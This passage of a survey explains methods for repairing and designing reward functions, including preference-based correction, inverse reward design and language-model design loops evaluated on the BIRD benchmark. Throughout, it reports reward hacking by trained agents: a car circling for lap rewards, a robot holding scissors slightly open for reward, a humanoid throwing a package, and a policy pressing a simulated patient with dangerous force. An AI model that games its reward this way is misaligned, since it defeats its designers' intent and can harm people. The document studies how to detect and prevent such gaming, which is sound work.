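$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

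The correction, g, is a neural network whose output starts at zero. For any proxy reward function, some g turns it into the true one. The hope is that g needs to change the reward for only a few transitions, so learning it should take fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward function.

PBRR also needs a *reference policy*, such as hand-written rules or a policy that imitates a few human demonstrations. The reference policy can be mediocre. Each round has four steps:

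1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Record trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Pair each trajectory from one policy with each from the other, and ask a person which of the two is better.
4. Fit g again, using all the preferences collected so far.

The circling car shows why the fourth step needs care. Its drive of 50 laps returns 120, while a direct drive, which the reference policy might supply, returns 70. The person prefers the direct drive. The algorithm can match that preference by raising the reward along the direct route or by lowering the reward for laps, and the usual cross-entropy loss treats the two alike. PBRR adds two terms that favour the second option:

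$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $g(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of the corrections over a trajectory. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranks as the person does, and the second term discourages any correction to them. $D^-$ contains the pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly. For these, the third term discourages changes to the better trajectory, so the algorithm mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. The researchers chose this design because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too generous. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as preferences accumulate, so enough evidence can override that assumption.

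Suppose the first correction takes 1.1 off every lap, which leaves a lap worth 0.9. The bad drive now returns 65, five less than the direct drive. The loss relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which a person prefers the first trajectory with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))}}.$$

With a gap of 5, the model predicts the right choice 99.3% of the time, so fitting this pair any better would gain almost nothing. But each lap still earns a positive reward. In the next round, the car can drive 40 laps and arrive just in time, for a return of 106. The person again prefers the direct drive, which still returns 70. To fit this preference by changing the reward for laps, the correction has to make that reward negative. The first correction only exposed a better way to exploit the same flaw, which is why PBRR trains a new policy and asks the person to compare again.

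### Choosing what people compare

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that also adds a learned correction to an existing reward function but handles exploration differently. Its network receives the existing reward as an extra input. In the version that the PBRR researchers tested, people compare pairs of trajectories from the current policy, and the algorithm picks the pairs with the most uncertain predicted outcome.

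The tomato-watering grid shows how this can fail. A robot should water nine tomatoes, but one cell contains a sprinkler that makes them all look watered, so the proxy rewards the robot for standing there. The trained robot heads for the sprinkler and passes up to three tomatoes on the way. When a person compares two such trips, they prefer the one that waters more tomatoes. The correction therefore raises the reward along the path to the sprinkler, and the robot never learns to water the tomatoes in the rest of the grid. Cao and colleagues got good results with robot arms, perhaps because their starting rewards already led the robots part of the way to the goal.

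In the PBRR experiment, the reference policy watered three tomatoes in another part of the grid. Comparing the robot's behaviour with this policy shows that waiting at the sprinkler is bad. But with the ordinary loss, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the robot learned to copy it. PBRR's loss lowered the reward at the sprinkler and left the original reward unchanged in the rest of the grid, so the robot still had a reason to go to those other areas.

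Learning a reward function from scratch failed in another way. After 1,800 comparisons in which the behaviour that watered more tomatoes was always preferred, the learned function rewarded the robot every time it entered a tomato's cell. The true reward function rewards only the first visit. As a result, the robot stayed at one tomato.

### What the theory guarantees

The researchers prove two results about PBRR. The first concerns cumulative regret, the total return lost over T rounds compared with always using the best policy. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it is at most on the order of

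$$C_1\sqrt{T}\,\Big((\kappa + BW)\,d + \kappa W\sqrt{\lambda d}\Big).$$

The proof assumes that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of d known features, and that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. W limits the size of the weights, and B limits the size of the features. κ measures how flat the Bradley-Terry curve becomes when one trajectory is far better than the other, and λ stabilises the estimate of the weights. This version also assumes that the environment's response to each action is known. A second version drops that assumption for environments with finitely many states and actions.

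Because the bound grows with the square root of T, halving the average loss per round takes about four times as many rounds. Apart from $C_1$, the bound is the same as that of an earlier algorithm that learns a reward function from scratch, so only the experiments, not the theorem, support the claim that starting from the designer's proxy saves comparisons.

The bound applies to a more elaborate version of PBRR that keeps a list of every policy that could still be the best. If the trained policy and the reference policy are both on the list, the algorithm measures how much a comparison between them could reveal. $C_1$, a number of at least 1, sets how much less informative this pair may be than the most informative pair on the list before the algorithm switches to that pair. Nobody can compute such a list for a complex task, so the main experiments leave this step out and the bound doesn't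 cover them. The researchers checked the result in three random environments with six situations each, where regret grew more slowly than the square root of T. They had to shrink the algorithm's margin of uncertainty to run the check, because too wide a margin wouldn't eliminate any policies in a feasible number of rounds.

The second result is that, in the simpler version, if training produces the same policy in two successive rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free preferences based on regret instead of return, comparisons that cover everything the two policies can do, and a correction that fits all those comparisons. The experiments used noisy preferences based on return, so they don't meet these conditions either.

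Matching the reference policy also doesn't guarantee the best behaviour. Suppose a repaired reward function leads the car to take the ring road, the reference policy goes through the city centre, and the best route follows the river. The person prefers the ring road to the centre, and the original proxy also gives it a higher reward. The loss then discourages any further correction, and nobody compares the river route with the others.

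### Experiments with simulated preferences

The researchers tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks described earlier, as well as the tomato grid. Because human experts would have cost too much, a program that knew the true reward function made the choices, with some randomness. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task.

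After two rounds, PBRR's policies did much better than those of every rival method in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, traffic, PBRR tied with learning a reward function from scratch. The researchers later extended the comparison to nine runs per task. In the three tasks other than traffic, PBRR beat each rival by a statistically significant margin in at least one round, and no rival significantly beat it after the first round of preferences. Its policies also did better than the reference policy in all four tasks. Both of PBRR's main parts contributed to its performance. Replacing its loss with the ordinary one made it less stable, and the rival repair methods caught up only in traffic when given PBRR's loss.

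PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with the original one, apparently because the reference policy only has to behave differently from the trained policy. PBRR could also repair reward functions that were too harsh, although the one for the tomato grid took more comparisons. When the starting reward function was a random neural network, PBRR never reached near-optimal performance in the tomato grid. A random network has nothing worth repairing, so the researchers recommend learning the reward function from scratch in that case.

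PBRR may use fewer comparisons than its rivals, but it still uses a lot. Two rounds of the pandemic task take 12,482 comparisons, or about 100 hours at 30 seconds each. This somewhat overstates the work, because each round's pairs come from only 158 episodes, which a consistent person could rank with about a thousand comparisons. But each episode covers 192 decisions about lockdown rules, so 30 seconds per comparison may be too little.

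A repaired function can also fail under longer training. When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired functions for more steps than they had used during the repair, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. They advise training the final agent for about as long as the agents used in the repair. That is sensible, but it means the repaired insulin function works only for a certain length of training, which is a form of reward overfitting.

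Rare failures are harder to correct, because a small sample of trips will probably not include one. Even if the sample includes a crash, the person will prefer almost any other drive, and that answer doesn't distinguish a penalty of 100 from one of 999,990. The designer still has to set the crash penalty by asking about risk, and should recalculate the indifference point after each repair. The correction is a neural network that nobody can read, but it returns a number for every step, so the designer can do the calculation as before. The designer can also list the transitions with the largest corrections. If they are all moves away from the destination, subtracting 1 for each block lost would be a simpler repair that people can check.

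### Treating the written reward as evidence

PBRR can correct only behaviour that somebody has seen. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) deals with situations the designer never considered. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and drives straight into it.

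Their solution is for the robot to treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, given the environments she had in mind. If $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights she wrote and $w^*$ the set she intended, the probability that she writes $\tilde{w}$ is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{x}\big).$$

M is the environment she designed for, and $\tilde{x}$ lists the average outcome totals of an agent that follows $\tilde{w}$ there, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. The product $w^{*\top}\tilde{x}$ is therefore that agent's expected return under the intended weights. The number β expresses how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 she writes weights at random, and at large values she nearly always writes weights that lead to the best behaviour in M. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the intended weights are w is then

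$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{x})}{Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{x}')\,d\tilde{w}'.$$

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing what Alice wrote. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential over every set of weights $\tilde{w}'$ she could have written, where $\tilde{x}'$ stands for the outcome totals each set would produce.

An example shows how this protects the robot. Alice's reward function gives 10 for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for each cell of dirt and 3 for each cell of grass. It treats lava like dirt. Suppose the reward function she really wants subtracts either 1 or 100 for each cell of lava.

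| Map | Cells on the route | Return if lava costs 1 | Return if lava costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 dirt | 4 | 4 |
| Training | 4 grass | -2 | -2 |
| New | 2 dirt, 2 lava | 6 | -192 |
| New | 8 dirt | 2 | 2 |

Suppose also that Alice could have written only two reward functions, one for each training route, and that β = 1. The probability that she writes the one that leads along the dirt is

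$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + e^{-2}} \approx 0.998$$

whether lava costs 1 or 100, because no training route touches lava. Her choice therefore provides no evidence about lava. If the two possibilities started out equally likely, they still are.

On the new map, a robot that takes Alice's function literally crosses the lava, for a return of 6 instead of the detour's 2. A robot that weights both possibilities equally expects (6 - 192)/2 = -93 from the lava route and takes the detour. But if it had started with only a 1% belief in the high cost, it would still cross, because the lava route's expected return would be about 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among reward functions sampled from the posterior. The lava route's worst case is -192, so the robot takes the detour.

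The result depends on what Alice tested. Suppose her training map had included both the lava shortcut and the detour, and she had still written a function that led across the lava. If the penalty for lava were 100, she would do that with probability of about $e^{-194}$, so the robot could safely conclude that she doesn't mind lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training map had no lava, but about 5% of the cells in the test maps did. A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward function literally. It also coped with a form of reward hacking in which two sensors gave matching readings during training but conflicting readings for lava, which one classified as grass and the other as the target. The robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

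In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each cell and no lava detector. The method still worked well when the reward function used those measurements directly. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as target before the robot's planning accounted for the risk of entering it.

For a self-driving car, the equivalent of lava might be a wet road. If the designer tested the car only in clear weather, it can't infer how she values speed in the rain, so it slows down. But the same caution would keep it off a new bypass that is safer than the old road. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids unfamiliar situations that would turn out well, and they expect it to need to ask the designer further questions. The method also assumes that some weighting of the available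 measurements comes close to what the designer wants. The researchers tested it only with simulated designers, whose mistakes may be more regular than those of real ones.

### One reward function per environment

Ratner and colleagues use the same idea to make the designer's work easier. Instead of one reward function for all the training environments, the designer writes a separate one for each. An algorithm then looks for weights that explain them all. If $\tilde{w}_i$ is the function written for environment $M_i$, the posterior is

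$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}_1, \dots, \tilde{w}_N) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w, M_i).$$

The agent plans with the average of the weights under this distribution.

In the earlier example of two cities, stakeholders want a steady driving style. A penalty of 2 to 16 minutes per hard stop produces it in city 1, and 5 to 10 minutes in city 2. A designer who tries each city separately might settle on 3 minutes for the first and 6 for the second. Averaging them gives 4.5, which is too low for city 2. The algorithm instead finds the penalties that would produce the behaviour the designer approved in each city. If the designer makes no mistakes and every penalty was equally likely at the start, these range from 5 to 10 minutes. The average of that range, 7.5, works in both cities.

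Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people recruited online. In the first study, 30 participants set the weights for a robot crossing five grids. In the second, 60 set four weights for a robot arm that had to move past a person and a vase. Everyone designed rewards separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. On average across the two studies, designing them separately took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for speed and ease of use. It still led to significantly less regret when the researchers applied the same kind of inference to the jointly designed function, so the improvement didn't come from the algorithm alone.

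Three follow-up studies with 80 people each tested when the method helps. It worked best when each grid contained three or four of the five terrain types. The trade-off was easy with either method when there were only two types, while all five required the designer to set every weight at once, which is as hard as the joint method. The time saving was significant with five grids but not with three, seven or nine, although regret stayed lower overall.

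These are the largest studies of people discussed in this section, and they support the method for problems where people are shown the correct path and only have to find weights that reproduce it. A real designer also has to decide what good behaviour looks like, which may be the harder part in an unfamiliar environment. The paths were also deterministic, so the studies don't show whether separate designs would help people set a penalty for rare crashes.

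### Finding the next environment to test

Separate designs leave open which environments the designer should work on. He and Dragan have the algorithm choose. After each design, it picks the environment M that should reduce uncertainty about the intended weights the most:

$$f(M) = H[w] - \mathbb{E}\big[H[w \mid \text{new design for } M]\big].$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the expectation is over the designs the designer might produce. The designer sees how the agent behaves under the current reward function in the chosen environment, then revises the reward function.

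In the two-city example, the design for city 1 leaves any penalty from 2 to 16 minutes possible. In city 2, the car would be brisk with a penalty below 5, steady from 5 to 10, and crawl above 10. If all the remaining penalties are equally likely, a careful design for city 2 yields about 1.5 bits of information. A third city where every remaining penalty leads to the same driving would yield no information, however bad its traffic is.

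He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane past other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward function had six terms. With simulated designers, the chosen environments led to less regret than random ones or ones with the most crowded roads. One chosen environment had only two other cars, yet the current reward function led to a crash there.

They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who revised a reward function over four rounds under each method. Nobody knew the true reward function, so the researchers counted violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations on average when the algorithm had chosen the environments. In some of those environments, the car broke no rules but narrowly missed another car. A search for rule violations would have overlooked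 these near misses.

The method needs a large set of environments that includes the situations the car will encounter after deployment. It also has to compute the best behaviour for every candidate reward function in every candidate environment. This was feasible for a car with simple, known physics, but it would take too much computation if finding each behaviour required a full run of reinforcement learning. He and Dragan leave that problem open, and they do not guarantee that the algorithm will find every serious failure.

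### When the feedback is wrong or a feature is missing

All four methods rely on people being mostly right, but they ask for different kinds of help.

| Method | What people provide | What else it needs | How an error spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBRR | Many comparisons of trajectories | A useful proxy, a reference policy and repeated training | The correction fits the wrong preferences |
| Inverse reward design | One reward function and the environments it was for | Outcome measures that can express the true objective | A mistake in training looks intentional |
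| Divide and conquer | One reward function per environment | Environments that each involve only some of the outcomes | A careless design shifts the combined weights |
| Assisted design | Repeated revisions in chosen environments | A wide range of environments and fast planning | A careless revision also affects which environment comes next |

Random errors in the preferences do limited harm. In the tomato grid, PBRR performed as well as before when the preferences became slightly noisier. It did worse when the noise doubled, so that accuracy on a pair once judged correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%. Nobody tested systematic errors. If the people comparing drives see only the view from the passenger seat, they may consistently prefer a fast car that frightens cyclists, and more comparisons would make the correction fit that mistake more closely.

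The other three methods can reduce the effect of an error by lowering β. Suppose a designer carelessly approves brisk driving in city 2. With a high β, the algorithm restricts the penalty for a hard stop to between 2 and 5 minutes, which excludes every correct value. With a lower β, designs for other cities can outweigh the mistake, but the designer needs more of them. A simple way to catch such mistakes would be to leave a few designs out of the calculation and check whether the combined weights reproduce the behaviour approved in them.

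A missing feature is often worse, because no choice of weights can make up for it. If a car's reward function has no term for comfort, designing separate reward functions for ten cities won't add one. PBRR is more flexible, because its correction can learn to penalise hard braking if the car observes its own acceleration, even though nobody has named hard braking as an outcome. But it can't learn to penalise noise that wakes people along the route if the car has no information about noise.

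He and Dragan allow the designer to add a feature later. The algorithm then measures the new feature in all the earlier environments and recalculates the posterior with one more weight. This keeps the earlier work, but it treats every earlier design as evidence about the new feature. If the designer approved a drive with ten hard stops because comfort hadn't occurred to her, the algorithm will infer that she doesn't mind hard stops. She should review the old drives before including them.

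*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* lists other repair methods that use richer human feedback, such as better actions or explanations of which features mattered. Some newer systems rewrite the reward code instead, which lets them add a term the designer forgot. In *CRAFT* (2025), one model looks at the failed behaviour and gives advice, which a language model uses to write a new reward function. *ROOT* (2026) also plans which parts of the old function to keep, and trains a policy from scratch to test each version.

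## Can language models carry out the design loop?

CRAFT and ROOT use a language model to rewrite a reward function after a failure. Other systems automate the whole trial-and-error process of reward design. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system that many later ones build on. These systems are good at finding reward functions that raise a given score. The evidence on whether the trained agents then behave as people want is less encouraging.

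### One round of the loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides the loop into five stages:

1. Generate: a language model reads the task description, and usually the environment's source code, and writes candidate reward functions in Python.
2. Verify: software checks that the code runs. Some methods also try to reject poor candidates at this point.
3. Train: a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining candidate.
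4. Evaluate: the system measures how well each policy performs the task.
5. Select: the system keeps one or more of the best candidates, and the language model revises them in the next round.

In one run of Eureka, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed verification. After a million training steps with each function, the best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward function and gave the language model a record of how its components, such as rewards for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model used this record to revise the function.

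All eight candidates came from the same model and prompt, so a reward function that runs without errors can still be useless. The loop depends on the score in the fourth stage to tell good candidates from bad ones. It is a version of the search Singh and colleagues described, which looks for the training reward that makes a given learner do best on a fixed measure. The designer still has to get that measure right. A loop that scores cars by the share of trips they complete will rank a car that completes 98% and crashes on 2% above one that completes 97% and never crashes.

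As noted earlier, test trips can miss rare crashes, and this matters more as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a loop trains 80 cars that each crash on 1% of trips, and tests each car on 100 trips. About 29 of them will finish the test without a crash. The car the loop selects therefore needs a much longer test on new trips.

### Scores and model judges

Some methods, including Eureka, rank candidate reward functions by a score that comes with the benchmark, such as the agent's success rate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls these methods supervised. Unsupervised methods never use that score. Many use a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to judge how the trained agent behaves.

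A judge of this kind can detect faults that a success rate misses. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot that should walk up to a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. When trained on a reward function from Eureka, the robot threw the package instead, which counts as a success if the score records only where the package ends up.

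The RDA system has the model split the instruction into subtasks, rate each one from video of the trained robot, and explain the rating. In one round, the robot leaned on the box with its torso. The model rated the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" 0.5 out of 1, then changed the code so that moving the box earned reward only when both hands were touching it. By the second round, the robot was completing the task every time, but its average rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the rest of the search. A robot trained with Eureka's reward function was rated 0.28.

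The requirement about hands in this example was not in the instruction; the model added it in its list of subtasks. Many people would probably agree with it, but no person confirmed it. The list is now part of the task's definition, so a designer who uses such a system should read it as carefully as the reward code.

On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies averaged 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka's averaged 0.47, though Eureka's had a slightly higher success rate. On 12 simpler tasks with objects on a table, the ratings were much closer, at 0.95 and 0.87. GPT-4.1 gave these ratings, and GPT-5 was the judge inside the loop. Both are OpenAI models and may make the same mistakes, so the comparison is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

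### Which methods work best?

Published results are hard to compare because each system uses its own language model, training algorithm and tasks. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs 14 published methods in one framework. The researchers compared six of them on up to 21 simulated robotics tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four.

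REvolve did best overall, although RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. The original REvolve ranks candidates by people's preferences between pairs of videos, but the researchers ran an automated version that used the benchmark's own measures instead. Its strong result is therefore not evidence about whether human preferences help.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, over nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

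- showing the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking candidates by task success
- judging each candidate by the policy from the point in training when its own return peaked

With 95% confidence intervals, about one in 40 choices with no effect will look helpful by chance, so one of the four could be luck. Many of the choices that made no clear difference had seemed like good ideas to the researchers who proposed them, including the BIRD team in some cases.

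A simple recipe did better than any of the six published methods. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and added five features, such as showing the judge numerical data as well as images, to produce ERA-U. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's measures instead of the judge's ratings. ERA-S came first in the overall ranking and ERA-U second, and both kept their places when the researchers excluded every task used during development.

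More rounds did not bring the reward functions closer to the ones supplied with the benchmark. The researchers measured this for four methods using EPIC, the distance described earlier. On the ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. A reward function's distance also barely predicted how well its policy scored. The loop was finding rewards that suited the learner. This is a good reason to treat its output as a training reward and define the task separately.

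### Do high scores mean good behaviour?

Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each robot completed its task. For most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation |
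|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Robot arm moving objects | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | Simple moving bodies | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | Robot helping a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | Humanoid walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, people rated the robot more favorably than its score would suggest. It reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether its tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, people rated the robot much less favorably than its score would suggest. That score comes from the *reference reward*, the reward function supplied with the benchmark, which gives credit for moving forward upright even if the robot isn't walking in any ordinary sense.

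Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Nearly every humanoid clip got the lowest possible rating for naturalness, so this result alone doesn't show that high scorers behave worse than others. But the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much as the trained policies. The reference reward is therefore at fault, regardless of which algorithm optimises it.

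The most worrying case came from Assistax, where a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. The robot's policy scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward's contact-force terms evidently did not prevent this. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward function meant to represent the patient's preferences, so a designer who had checked both scores would have noticed the problem without watching any video.

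The study is small, and its correlations are rough. Both raters helped to write the paper and knew the study's purpose, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They overlapped on only 24 clips for completion, where their ratings had a correlation of 0.83, and on 17 for naturalness, where it was 0.54. The 95% confidence interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76, and HumanoidBench has just two tasks. The examples of bad behaviour, such as hopping backwards instead of walking, need less statistical support because few people would disagree about them.

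The researchers also compared a model judge with the human raters. On policies with low scores, the judge was about as close to the benchmark as people were. On policies with high scores, it was off by about 0.42 on average, while people were off by about 0.23. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a loop that relies on a model judge will have more trouble choosing between candidates as they improve. Giving the judge better evidence may help. In BIRD, the judge receives 20 images from each rollout, or one every 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode, and the images don't show how hard a robot is pressing. The researchers recommend giving judges measurements such as speed when the task depends on them.

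### How often do agents game these rewards?

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted failures among reward functions that two automated systems generated for 20 tasks with a pair of simulated robot hands. The systems were Eureka and URDP, which combines a language model with a statistical search for good weights.

| Outcome of training | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
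| High reward, low success (gaming) | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Reward and success both near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |

They identified gaming from training curves in which the reward surged while the success rate stayed low, as in Knox's comparison of training return and true return. They gave no numerical threshold for either, so another team might get a different count. In one case, two robot hands had to open scissors, and the language model had added a reward for the scissors being open. The agent held them slightly open and collected reward at every step without finishing the task. Participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study made the same mistake when they rewarded an agent for standing at the water.

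These percentages describe candidate reward functions, and Eureka would normally discard a candidate with a low success rate. They also leave out the failures most likely to survive selection. A robot that throws its package to the target has a high reward and a high success rate, so it doesn't count as gaming. The rate of unwanted behaviour among the reward functions a loop finally selects could therefore be lower or higher than 10.4%.

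Yang and colleagues try to prevent gaming by working out which reward components affect success. They trained 4,200 policies on 14 tasks with different weights on the components, and used the results to build a graph of causes and effects. The language model then writes a reward function for a new task in one pass, leaving out components that have no path to success in the graph. On six new tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 85% of the time on average. When the language model guessed the graph, without the training results, the average was 9%.

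The 4,200 training runs are enough for more than 50 full Eureka searches of 80 candidates each, so the method saves computing only for a team with many similar tasks. The method also relies on the success measure it is given, so if throwing the package counts as success, the graph will keep whatever components encourage throwing.

### Which alignment checks do the loops contain?

The methods differ in how they choose or revise a reward function, and in whether they test it against anything besides a score.

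| Method | Basis for choosing or revising | Check related to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Benchmark score and reward components | None in the standard version |
| Text2Reward, interactive version | A person's written comments on videos | The person's judgement |
| REvolve, original version | People's preferences between videos, and their comments | Those preferences |
| CARD | Training curves, success rates and example trajectories | Successful trajectories must score above failed ones |
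| RDA | A model's ratings of images | A rating for each subtask |

CARD's check comes closest to the tests Knox and colleagues recommend. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes it, CARD stores trajectories from earlier rounds. When the language model writes a new reward function, CARD checks whether the function scores the successful trajectories above the failed ones. If it doesn't, CARD rejects the function without training a policy. This automatic preference test takes far less computing than a training run.

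The test is only as reliable as the label "successful". In the BIRD experiments, it had no effect outside Meta-World because it needs a success flag that only the Meta-World tasks provide. The test also treats all failures alike. For example, a reward function could return 10 when a car arrives, 9 when it crashes and 0 when it stays parked. This function would pass because every arrival scores above every failure, even though it favours driving over staying parked when a crash is certain.

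If a check is too easy, it may not reject any reward functions. While developing ERA-U, the BIRD researchers required each candidate reward function to give an expert policy more reward than a random one. All of the candidates tested, about 600, passed, so the researchers dropped the test. A test that compared a careful policy with a slightly reckless one would have been harder to pass.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar but more demanding test on a real robot. People steered it through three tasks, producing 25 successes and 25 failures for each, or 625 success-failure pairs per task. Reward functions written with the help of the causal graph ranked the success higher in about 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% for those written without it and 50% for guessing. However, the researchers compared average reward per step, while an agent maximises total reward, or return. If a success earns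 1 per step for 100 steps and a failure earns 0.5 per step for 1,000 steps, the success has the higher average but the failure has five times the return. The scissors agent gained its reward by holding on in this way, so a designer should compare returns as well.

*PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "alignment" in a different sense. Its system uses language models to write rewards for an agent that designs game levels, and includes a step called self-alignment. An agent acts at random for an episode, and the language model adjusts the reward function if the resulting rewards are too large or vary too little. This makes the rewards easier to learn from, but it doesn't test whether they match anyone's preferences.

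None of the 14 methods in BIRD appears to calculate an indifference point, compare gambles or keep the definition of the task separate from the shaping. They also don't routinely retest the selected reward function with a different learning algorithm, although Booth and colleagues' results suggest this is necessary before reusing it. Most of these checks would be easy to add because the candidates are ordinary code, so software could calculate their returns on a few hand-written drives in seconds. The risk checks matter most for the measure that ranks the candidates, because every round of the loop pushes the agent towards behaviour that scores well on that measure.

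### What to automate and what to review

The main argument for automation is that people are not very good at writing reward functions. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, Eureka's reward functions did at least as well as expert-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks (83%). The experts were the researchers who had created the tasks, and the learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit their rewards. Eureka also had an advantage, because it could try up to 400 reward functions per task and choose among them using the same measure on which it was compared with the experts. A person has no time for that, which is another reason to automate the search. On the humanoid tasks that Lee and colleagues used, policies trained on the benchmark's own hand-written rewards succeeded only 8% of the time.

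A person can also improve the loop's results by writing the first reward function. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka this way, the result beat both the human-written function and Eureka working alone on every task they tried, even where the human-written function was poor. They suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but struggle to combine them, which fits what Booth and colleagues saw in their participants.

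The argument for human review is that somebody has to notice when the score is wrong. Ma and colleagues had a person guide Eureka with written comments while it taught a humanoid to run. They then showed 20 people a video of the result next to one of a humanoid trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the human-guided version, which ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait. The speed-based score did not measure that improvement. In the BIRD study, people found that some task descriptions were inaccurate and that the model judge had been rating clips in which the outcome wasn't visible.

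Human reviewers need suitable evidence too, since the raters on Assistax could not see contact force any better than a model could. Reviewers' own doubts may also be a poor guide to what they should recheck. In the BIRD study, low-confidence ratings were no less accurate than medium-confidence ones, although the sample was too small to be conclusive.

A sensible division of labour would have people write the score, check it for risk and missing outcomes, and approve the list of subtasks if a model judge uses one. Software can then search for a training reward. Before accepting the highest-scoring reward, people should watch the agent trained with it attempt new tasks, with forces, speeds and near misses displayed next to the video.

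*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger language models will widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. This is still a guess, because the researchers did not compare models of different strengths, but it is plausible. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited flaws that weaker agents did not, and a language model that designs better training rewards makes any agent more capable of raising its score.

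## How are rewards checked when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model trains on many kinds of task, and most of them need their own way of scoring, whereas a self-driving car could train on thousands of roads with one reward function. The model writes an answer, or takes a long series of actions such as reading files, editing code and running commands, and a *grader* scores the result. Developers call the instructions, files, tools and grader together an *environment*. Checking the reward therefore means checking many graders, as well as the tasks, because even a perfect grader is no help if the task can't be done as instructed.

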